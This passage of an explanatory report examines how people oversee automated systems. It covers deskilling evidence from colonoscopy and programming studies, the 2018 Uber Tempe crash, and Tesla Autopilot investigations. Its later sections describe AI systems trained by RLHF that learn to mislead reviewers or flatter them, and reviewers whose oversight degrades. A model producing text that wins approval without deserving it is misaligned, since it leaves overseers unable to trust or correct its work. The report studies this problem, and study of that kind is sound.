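Monitoring the computer is no easier, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

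Her final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. She also warned that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned from manual control, which later generations would not have. She gives reasons to expect skills to fade but does not estimate how fast.

### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

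The best-known measurement of deskilling from AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The AI was used on some dates and not on others, so the doctors still did many procedures without it.

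In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study nearly doubled, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but this adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences. In Science Media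 Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

The doctors may also have tried less hard without losing any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have helped distinguish reduced effort from reduced skill. To rule out other trends, they argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months, but this also makes a rapid loss of skill from AI less plausible. The harm to patients is uncertain too, since the average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

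The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after they had access to AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before and 27.2 percent after. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but there was almost no change after adjustment for differences between patients.

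Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore disappear once people go back to working alone. But the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is statistically compatible with a fall to about 23 percent. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

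Other evidence from hospitals is sparse. Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites as reassuring a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI arrived. Pedersen and colleagues caution that this study lasted three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

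### Beginners who never gain the skill

The Polish doctors had practised for an average of more than 27 years, so they already had skills to lose. Beginners who rely on AI may fail to acquire such skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers, who had to complete two short tasks using an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

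Participants who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who had not, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI users also did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, so even experienced people can fail to learn a new skill.

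How people used the AI seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In the three that involved asking for explanations or thinking the problem through, average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In the other three, they ranged from 24 to 39 percent. But the six groups contained about 26 people in total, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants chose their own way of working. The higher scores may therefore have come from better learners who also asked better questions.

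Two larger experiments also found that people did worse after losing access to AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better during practice than those without it, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people solved fraction problems. Once the researchers removed the AI, its former users solved 71 percent of the final problems, while people who had never had it solved 77 percent.

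Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students without AI averaged 56.3 percent, and those allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead. Most students in it used AI mainly to understand the material. The few who had AI do the work for them submitted better essays at first, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later.

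The instructions may explain part of the difference. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and paid them according to their performance. If the instructions matter, a hospital that rewards junior doctors for clearing drafts quickly is closer to Shen and Tamkin's experiment. But the tasks also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the instructions made a difference.

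Other results suggest that AI can help people learn a profession. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a piece of work did better later without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. People who already know a subject may learn more easily from an AI's draft.

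Most of these experiments lasted from an hour to a few weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that a lower score soon after using AI does not establish a lasting loss of skill. It also describes a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which estimated that AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. The study was not randomised, but it suggests that the effect can outlast a laboratory session.

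### Where future reviewers come from

An expert whose skill has faded may recover it with practice, but a beginner who never acquired it needs the original training and somebody able to give it. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) explains how law firms have traditionally provided this training. A junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up, and the junior revises it. Over several years of this work, the junior becomes a senior lawyer. If an AI writes the first draft, the firm still gets the memorandum, but the junior may miss much of the training.

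The loss could be hard to notice. Suppose a hospital has 40 doctors who review drafted orders, all of whom learned to prescribe without AI and miss 20 percent of harmful orders. Each year two of them retire, and the hospital replaces them with doctors who trained with the tool and miss 40 percent. After ten years, the average miss rate has risen from 20 to 30 percent, assuming everyone reviews the same number of orders. No individual doctor has become worse, so a hospital that only looked for declining skills would find nothing wrong. (The 40 percent is invented, since none of these experiments measured how well people trained with AI review its output years later.)

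Work done with AI is also a poor guide to who can review it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with the option of AI help, then without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the gap does not show that the help harmed them. Either way, they did better with AI than they could alone, so an employer who saw only their assisted results would have overestimated their skill.

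*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) points out that two competitive programmers can submit the same AI-assisted code even though one used the AI to learn and the other used it to avoid practice. Yao followed 10,419 users of a practice site from 2018 to 2025 and compared them with the entrants to supervised contests that ban AI. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who had acquired the skill.

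### Oversight that degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it to how developers train those agents. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence and consider alternatives, so they get worse at both. They come to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent answers or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

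Developers may then train the agent on the reviewers' approvals. A tired reviewer may approve a vague plan that an alert one might reject, because it reads well. If developers treat both approvals and rejections as reliable feedback, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers who receive more of these have even less reason to look closely, so their next approvals are even less reliable as feedback.

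Some experiments with students and programmers found weaker unaided performance after AI use, while others found no decline or an improvement. But the participants were using AI to do a task, not reviewing its work, so the results can't establish that reviewing itself makes people worse reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which experienced developers relied on shortcuts while supervising coding agents, but those developers may have used similar shortcuts with human colleagues.

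The complete feedback loop is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They give no example of a model that changed because its reviewers became less skilled. They also say that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AIs, which makes human feedback a less reliable way to correct those models. This shift would also weaken the proposed loop, since fewer careless human approvals would reach the training data.

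They consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Part of their reply rests on users' own reports of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, but neither measures how many errors people miss. Their stronger reply is that agents may change faster than people can adapt to them.

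### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some lost skills may no longer matter. A programmer who forgets the exact spelling of a command can look it up. Partly for this reason, Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz and tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which they considered more important for supervising AI. The gap they found was therefore in knowledge a reviewer needs.

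In colonoscopy, a loss of unaided skill matters less if the AI is always on and makes up for it. The Norwegian trial gives this view some support, since inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 percent of patients with AI, compared with 31.9 percent before AI was introduced. The Polish figures are less encouraging. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced. Afterward, they found them in 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it is unclear whether the AI made up for the loss.

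Checking may also require a different skill from doing. An editor can find a flaw in an argument without being able to write the book, and a doctor can reject an antibiotic order for ten times the right dose without having chosen the drug. If so, hospitals could train doctors specifically in checking orders and worry less about how many orders they write themselves.

Even if checking is a separate skill, people may learn much of it by doing the work. The programmers without AI learned to find errors in code partly by making and fixing their own. Bainbridge's argument suggests that a doctor who memorises a list of drugs that interact with warfarin would remember it better if she had to use it when writing her own orders.

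## Supervised driving: the Tempe crash and Tesla Autopilot

Driving is the best-documented case of a company relying on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. Cars that partly drive themselves log what their sensors detected and when the driver steered or braked, and sometimes a camera records the driver's eyes. When a doctor signs a harmful order, by contrast, usually nobody can establish afterwards where she was looking or what she noticed. The driver watches the car but does not approve each action, so the car carries on if the driver does nothing.

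### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's own experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. The table is based on its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

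| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her; the label becomes "other", meaning an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | The label changes back to vehicle | Still looking down |
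| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label alternates between vehicle and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The label changes to bicycle, directly in the car's path; the system registers an emergency but holds off braking | Still looking down |
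| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. It then had no record of Herzberg's movement across the road and often predicted that she would stay where she was. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. As a result, it tracked her for more than four seconds before predicting a collision.

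The software then delayed braking for another second. Uber had designed this pause, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if its maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so with 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. At 40 mph, a car travels about 12 feet in that time.

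The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritise one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

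### How long a person needs to take over

*Takeover time* is the time a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and regain control. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Investigators who visited the road at night found that the streetlights lit her path well enough and that nothing blocked the view.

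About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, which gives a rough idea of her takeover time. If she had needed three seconds again, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software registered the emergency, would have come too late. An alert at the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, might have left her just enough time, because the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. But the software had not yet detected that Herzberg was in danger, and if it had sounded an alert for every object it detected, operators would soon have ignored it.

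Uber's system therefore depended on a person who was already watching the road, and Vasquez was not. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television program throughout the trip. She told investigators that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradict this.

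Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds. It happened on the same stretch about 23 minutes before the crash, and nothing went wrong. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB describes her distraction as typical of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a machine poorly because it usually works. Research on vigilance helps to explain why attention fades during such work, but it does not fully explain her distraction, because she also broke a rule against using phones.

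### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat at the wheel while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made events easier to record, and it gave both jobs to the driver. Uber said this allowed it to put more test cars on the road. At the time, Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, still used two operators (Fortune, 2019).

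A second person in the car might have been looking at the laptop when Herzberg crossed. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, a co-pilot with other work made no significant difference, which is a reason for caution about assuming that a second person would have helped. But someone in the passenger seat would probably have noticed Vasquez watching television, and she might not have started watching with somebody beside her.

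Uber also had a camera that filmed its operators, but managers rarely reviewed the videos unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which would show whether she watched the road.

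According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

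The NTSB does not assign legal fault. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her case resembles a *moral crumple zone*, Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, except that Vasquez could have braked at any time.

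When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and limited the cars to 25 mph. It also removed the braking delay and stopped the software from discarding an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without the operator's help.

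### Hands on the wheel

Vasquez was a paid employee with three weeks of training, but Tesla gives a similar duty to ordinary drivers. Its Autopilot system steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Engineers classify such systems as Level 2, which means the car assists and the person remains responsible for driving.

For years, Tesla checked on drivers mainly by measuring torque, the small twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the car detected no torque for a while, it displayed a warning, then sounded one, and eventually locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The check is cheap because the car already has a torque sensor for power steering. But torque doesn't measure whether the driver is looking at the road. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive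 driver with a light grip can trigger a warning.

The NTSB investigated three fatal crashes that exposed this weakness. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway. The Board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods, and it called wheel torque a poor measure of a driver's engagement.

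In Mountain View, California, in 2018, Autopilot steered a car out of its lane and into a highway barrier while the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The Board again criticised how Tesla monitored drivers. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, another Tesla hit a crossing truck, much as one had in Williston. This time the Board also faulted Tesla for letting people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

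### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order carmakers to recall unsafe vehicles, began investigating Autopilot after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles attending earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

Investigators set aside 377 of these crashes because the evidence was inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was unrelated or not fully on. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, an object or a person in its path, killing 14 people in total and injuring 49.

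For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, longer than an attentive driver would have had in Tempe. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes with data on braking, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. In most cases, then, the drivers were not paying attention, and Tesla's check did not detect this.

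NHTSA's review shows how supervision failed in these crashes, but not how often it failed, because a driver who saw a stopped truck and braked in time produced no crash to review. If drivers caught 999 of every 1,000 dangerous situations, the remaining one might still look like the crashes in the table.

Another group of crashes shows that a driver may not know when part of the automation has switched off. In 55 cases, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds after the steering switched off.

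NHTSA attributed some of the drivers' inattention to Autopilot's design. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and turned off its automatic steering if they persisted. Other carmakers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed, which made it easier for the driver to stay involved. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", since competitors used words such as "assist" that imply a driver is still needed. It called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system they could use in many situations. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do, and linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

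### The 2023 recall

Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all those it had sold with Autopilot in the United States. It conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, a news site that covers the company, the update added checks when drivers turned on the steering feature, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic signals. It also suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

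On the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that had received the update and reports that preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. So drivers who disliked the extra supervision, and who may well have needed it most, could turn some of it off.

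Twenty crashes among two million cars cannot show whether the update reduced the crash rate, because the count leaves out how far the cars drove. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as having the update, or almost 99 percent. This is a good measure of how widely Tesla installed the software, but it doesn't measure whether people watched the road more closely.

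### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

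Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), $19.5 million of that share went to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

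Tesla says it will owe much less even if the verdict stands. Before the trial, the parties agreed to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory damages count. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla uses its own $43 million share, which would bring its total bill to $172 million. The plaintiffs use the full $129 million, which would put the cap at $387 million and leave the jury's award intact.

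Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, several groups filed briefs supporting the company. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to rule for Tesla, order a new trial, or at least reduce the punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

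The jury divided fault between the driver and Tesla, which shows that a driver's clear failure does not always excuse the company that relied on him. But the jury decided only one case, on the evidence before it, and an appeals court could still overturn the finding that Tesla was partly at fault.

### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, turns and traffic lights. It too is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to be ready to intervene at any moment.

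NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, a step required before it can seek a recall, as Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters. FSD relies on cameras, which sun glare, fog or dust can blind. Tesla gave it software to detect this and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the software either failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, as late as Vasquez was warned in Tempe.

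By July 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, suggested that the drivers may not have known that visibility had become too poor for the cameras, or that it was up to them to avoid the hazard. A driver who can see fog on the road still can't tell how badly it affects the software. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, Tesla's analysis found that an updated detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

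In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into cars that broke traffic laws with FSD on. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reported 58 complaints and incidents by then, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some cars had run red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In these cases, the driver has to catch the car's own mistake, often with only a moment between the first sign and the danger.

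In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Supervision had evidently failed in many of these cases too, but the cars were moving so slowly that the crashes caused only minor damage.

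Individual crashes are harder to interpret. In June 2026, a Tesla drove into a house in Texas and killed a woman. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using an automated driving system. The NTSB then found that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). In September, a Tesla left the road in Naples, Florida, and hit a traffic-light pole, killing a passenger. Tesla confirmed that Autopilot or FSD had been on, but this does not establish what caused the crash (UA.News, *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*, 2026).

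In October, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) cautions that investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If his account is right, the car neither woke him nor stopped in time, but the Texas case is a good reason to wait for the car's data before accepting it.

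### Watching the driver's eyes

Cameras can measure a driver's attention more directly than steering-wheel sensors can. General Motors and Ford use them to track the driver's head and eyes in their hands-free systems, and Tesla has added a cabin camera to its own checks. Investigators of the Uber crash could time each of Vasquez's glances from the car's video, so software analysing that video live could probably have detected that she was spending a third of the trip looking down.

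Cameras can detect closed eyes or a turned head, but they can miss a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else. They also protect people only if the car responds effectively, for example by slowing down when the driver ignores several alerts. A warning alone may not be enough for a driver who has fallen asleep, and frequent warnings can cause alert fatigue.

### Why crash rates are hard to compare

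Supervised cars could still be safer than ordinary ones. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB said that 36,560 people died on American highways in 2018 and linked the large majority of these deaths to human error. A driver who sometimes fails to supervise Autopilot might make more mistakes without it. A fair test would compare similar drivers on the same roads, with and without the system.

Public data are not sufficient for this comparison. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. Tesla's published crash rates count only crashes in which such devices deploy, so they leave out most milder crashes. But many rival carmakers rely on customers to report crashes, so Tesla may appear to have more crashes partly because it learns about more of them. NHTSA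 therefore gave more weight to how the crashes happened than to how many each company reported.

Supervised and driverless cars can also be driven on different roads. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* describes eight early crashes of Tesla's Cybercab, a car built for driverless taxi service. Four happened with no driver, at about 8 km/h or less, and caused only light damage. The other four happened in tests with a driver at the wheel, and two of these caused injuries. The test drivers were testing at high speeds, in one case at about 85 km/h on a highway, while the driverless cars stayed off highways, so the crashes don't show that the test drivers made the cars more dangerous.

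### Cars with nobody to supervise them

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have considerably fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is the company's own and depends on how it estimates the human rate, but it is evidence against the idea that a machine is safe only with a person ready to correct it. Nobody sits at the wheel of these cars, so Waymo has to build care into the driving system and can't count on a driver to make up for the system's flaws.

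Waymo's cars have also made mistakes, such as driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The company recalled its software in late 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, so NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether it worked, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones, according to the agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). In both cases, investigators can look for the cause in the software and the company's tests without first deciding whether a driver should have intervened.

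### From the road to the document

A doctor reviewing a drafted order has more time than a driver, because the order can wait, while a car at 70 mph covers about 300 feet during a three-second takeover. A hospital therefore can't use crash data to estimate what share of harmful orders its doctors will miss. The data are more relevant to coding agents that run without asking for approval, since an agent may delete files while the programmer looks away for a few seconds.

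But more time helps only a reviewer who uses it. Most of the drivers in the frontal crashes NHTSA examined had enough time to react but braked late or not at all. A hospital that gave its doctors five minutes per order instead of three might see little benefit if they spent the extra two on something else.

The Tempe crash also shows how a display can hide a machine's uncertainty. The software repeatedly changed its label for Herzberg, but the tablet beside Vasquez showed only the route and the car's movement. Similarly, a drafting tool may rate two doses as almost equally likely but present only one, with no sign that the choice was close. If it flagged close calls, the doctor would know which orders to recheck, as long as the flags were rare enough that she kept noticing them.

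Software for reviewing documents often has a check similar to Tesla's torque check. It may record that the doctor opened the order, scrolled to the end and ticked a box to confirm that she had read it. She can easily do all of this without thinking about the patient, so a hospital that treated these records as proof of careful review would be repeating Tesla's mistake of treating a hand on the wheel as proof of attention.

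Drivers at least find out about their worst mistakes, whereas the doctor in the warfarin case may never learn that her patient bled. Somebody called the emergency services within about two minutes of the Tempe crash, and investigators could then work backwards from the impact.

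## Outputs trained to win the reviewer's approval

A person supervising driving software can check it against the road, which looks the same whether or not the software has understood it. Someone reviewing an AI system's documents, however, has to find its mistakes in text that the system itself wrote. Developers commonly train such systems to produce text that people approve of, which improves many answers but can also make the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

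### Training on human ratings

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People read two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. Developers then train the original system to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

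Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the most widely used formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r is an answer's score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is right, whether a person with limited time thinks it is right, and what the reward model predicts people will think. Training directly raises only this predicted score, so a high score doesn't guarantee a right answer. Answers become more accurate to the extent that being right raises the score.

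### The best-looking of 100 drafts

The effect on a human check is easiest to see without any training. Suppose a tool writes 100 versions of a drug order and keeps the one that looks best to a reviewer. Each version's appearance is the sum of its quality and an error, which is the part of the good impression that it doesn't deserve:

appearance = quality + error

If quality and error vary independently on bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, appearance, which is their sum, has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of 100 versions scores about 3.5 on average. Because quality and error vary equally, half of that score is error on average.

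If error has twice the spread of quality, it has four times the variance and makes up four fifths of the winning score. The winner's score rises to about 5.6, but its average quality falls from about 1.8 to 1.1.

Selection still helps in both cases, because a version picked at random would have an average quality of 0. But it makes the reviewer's approval less informative. With equal spreads, a doctor who approves every order that scores above 2 would reject about 92 percent of unselected versions, and the ones she approved would have an average quality of 1.3. After selection, practically every order scores above 2, so she approves practically all of them, and the nurse learns nothing from her signature that the selection had not already established. When error has twice the spread of quality, about 11 percent of the selected versions are below average quality, and she approves those too.

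She would still add something if she judged the order by information that wasn't used in the selection, such as the letter from the warfarin clinic.

Averaging the ratings of 100 people would cut the spread of the error to a tenth of a single rater's if their mistakes were unrelated. But it would not remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for confident prose.

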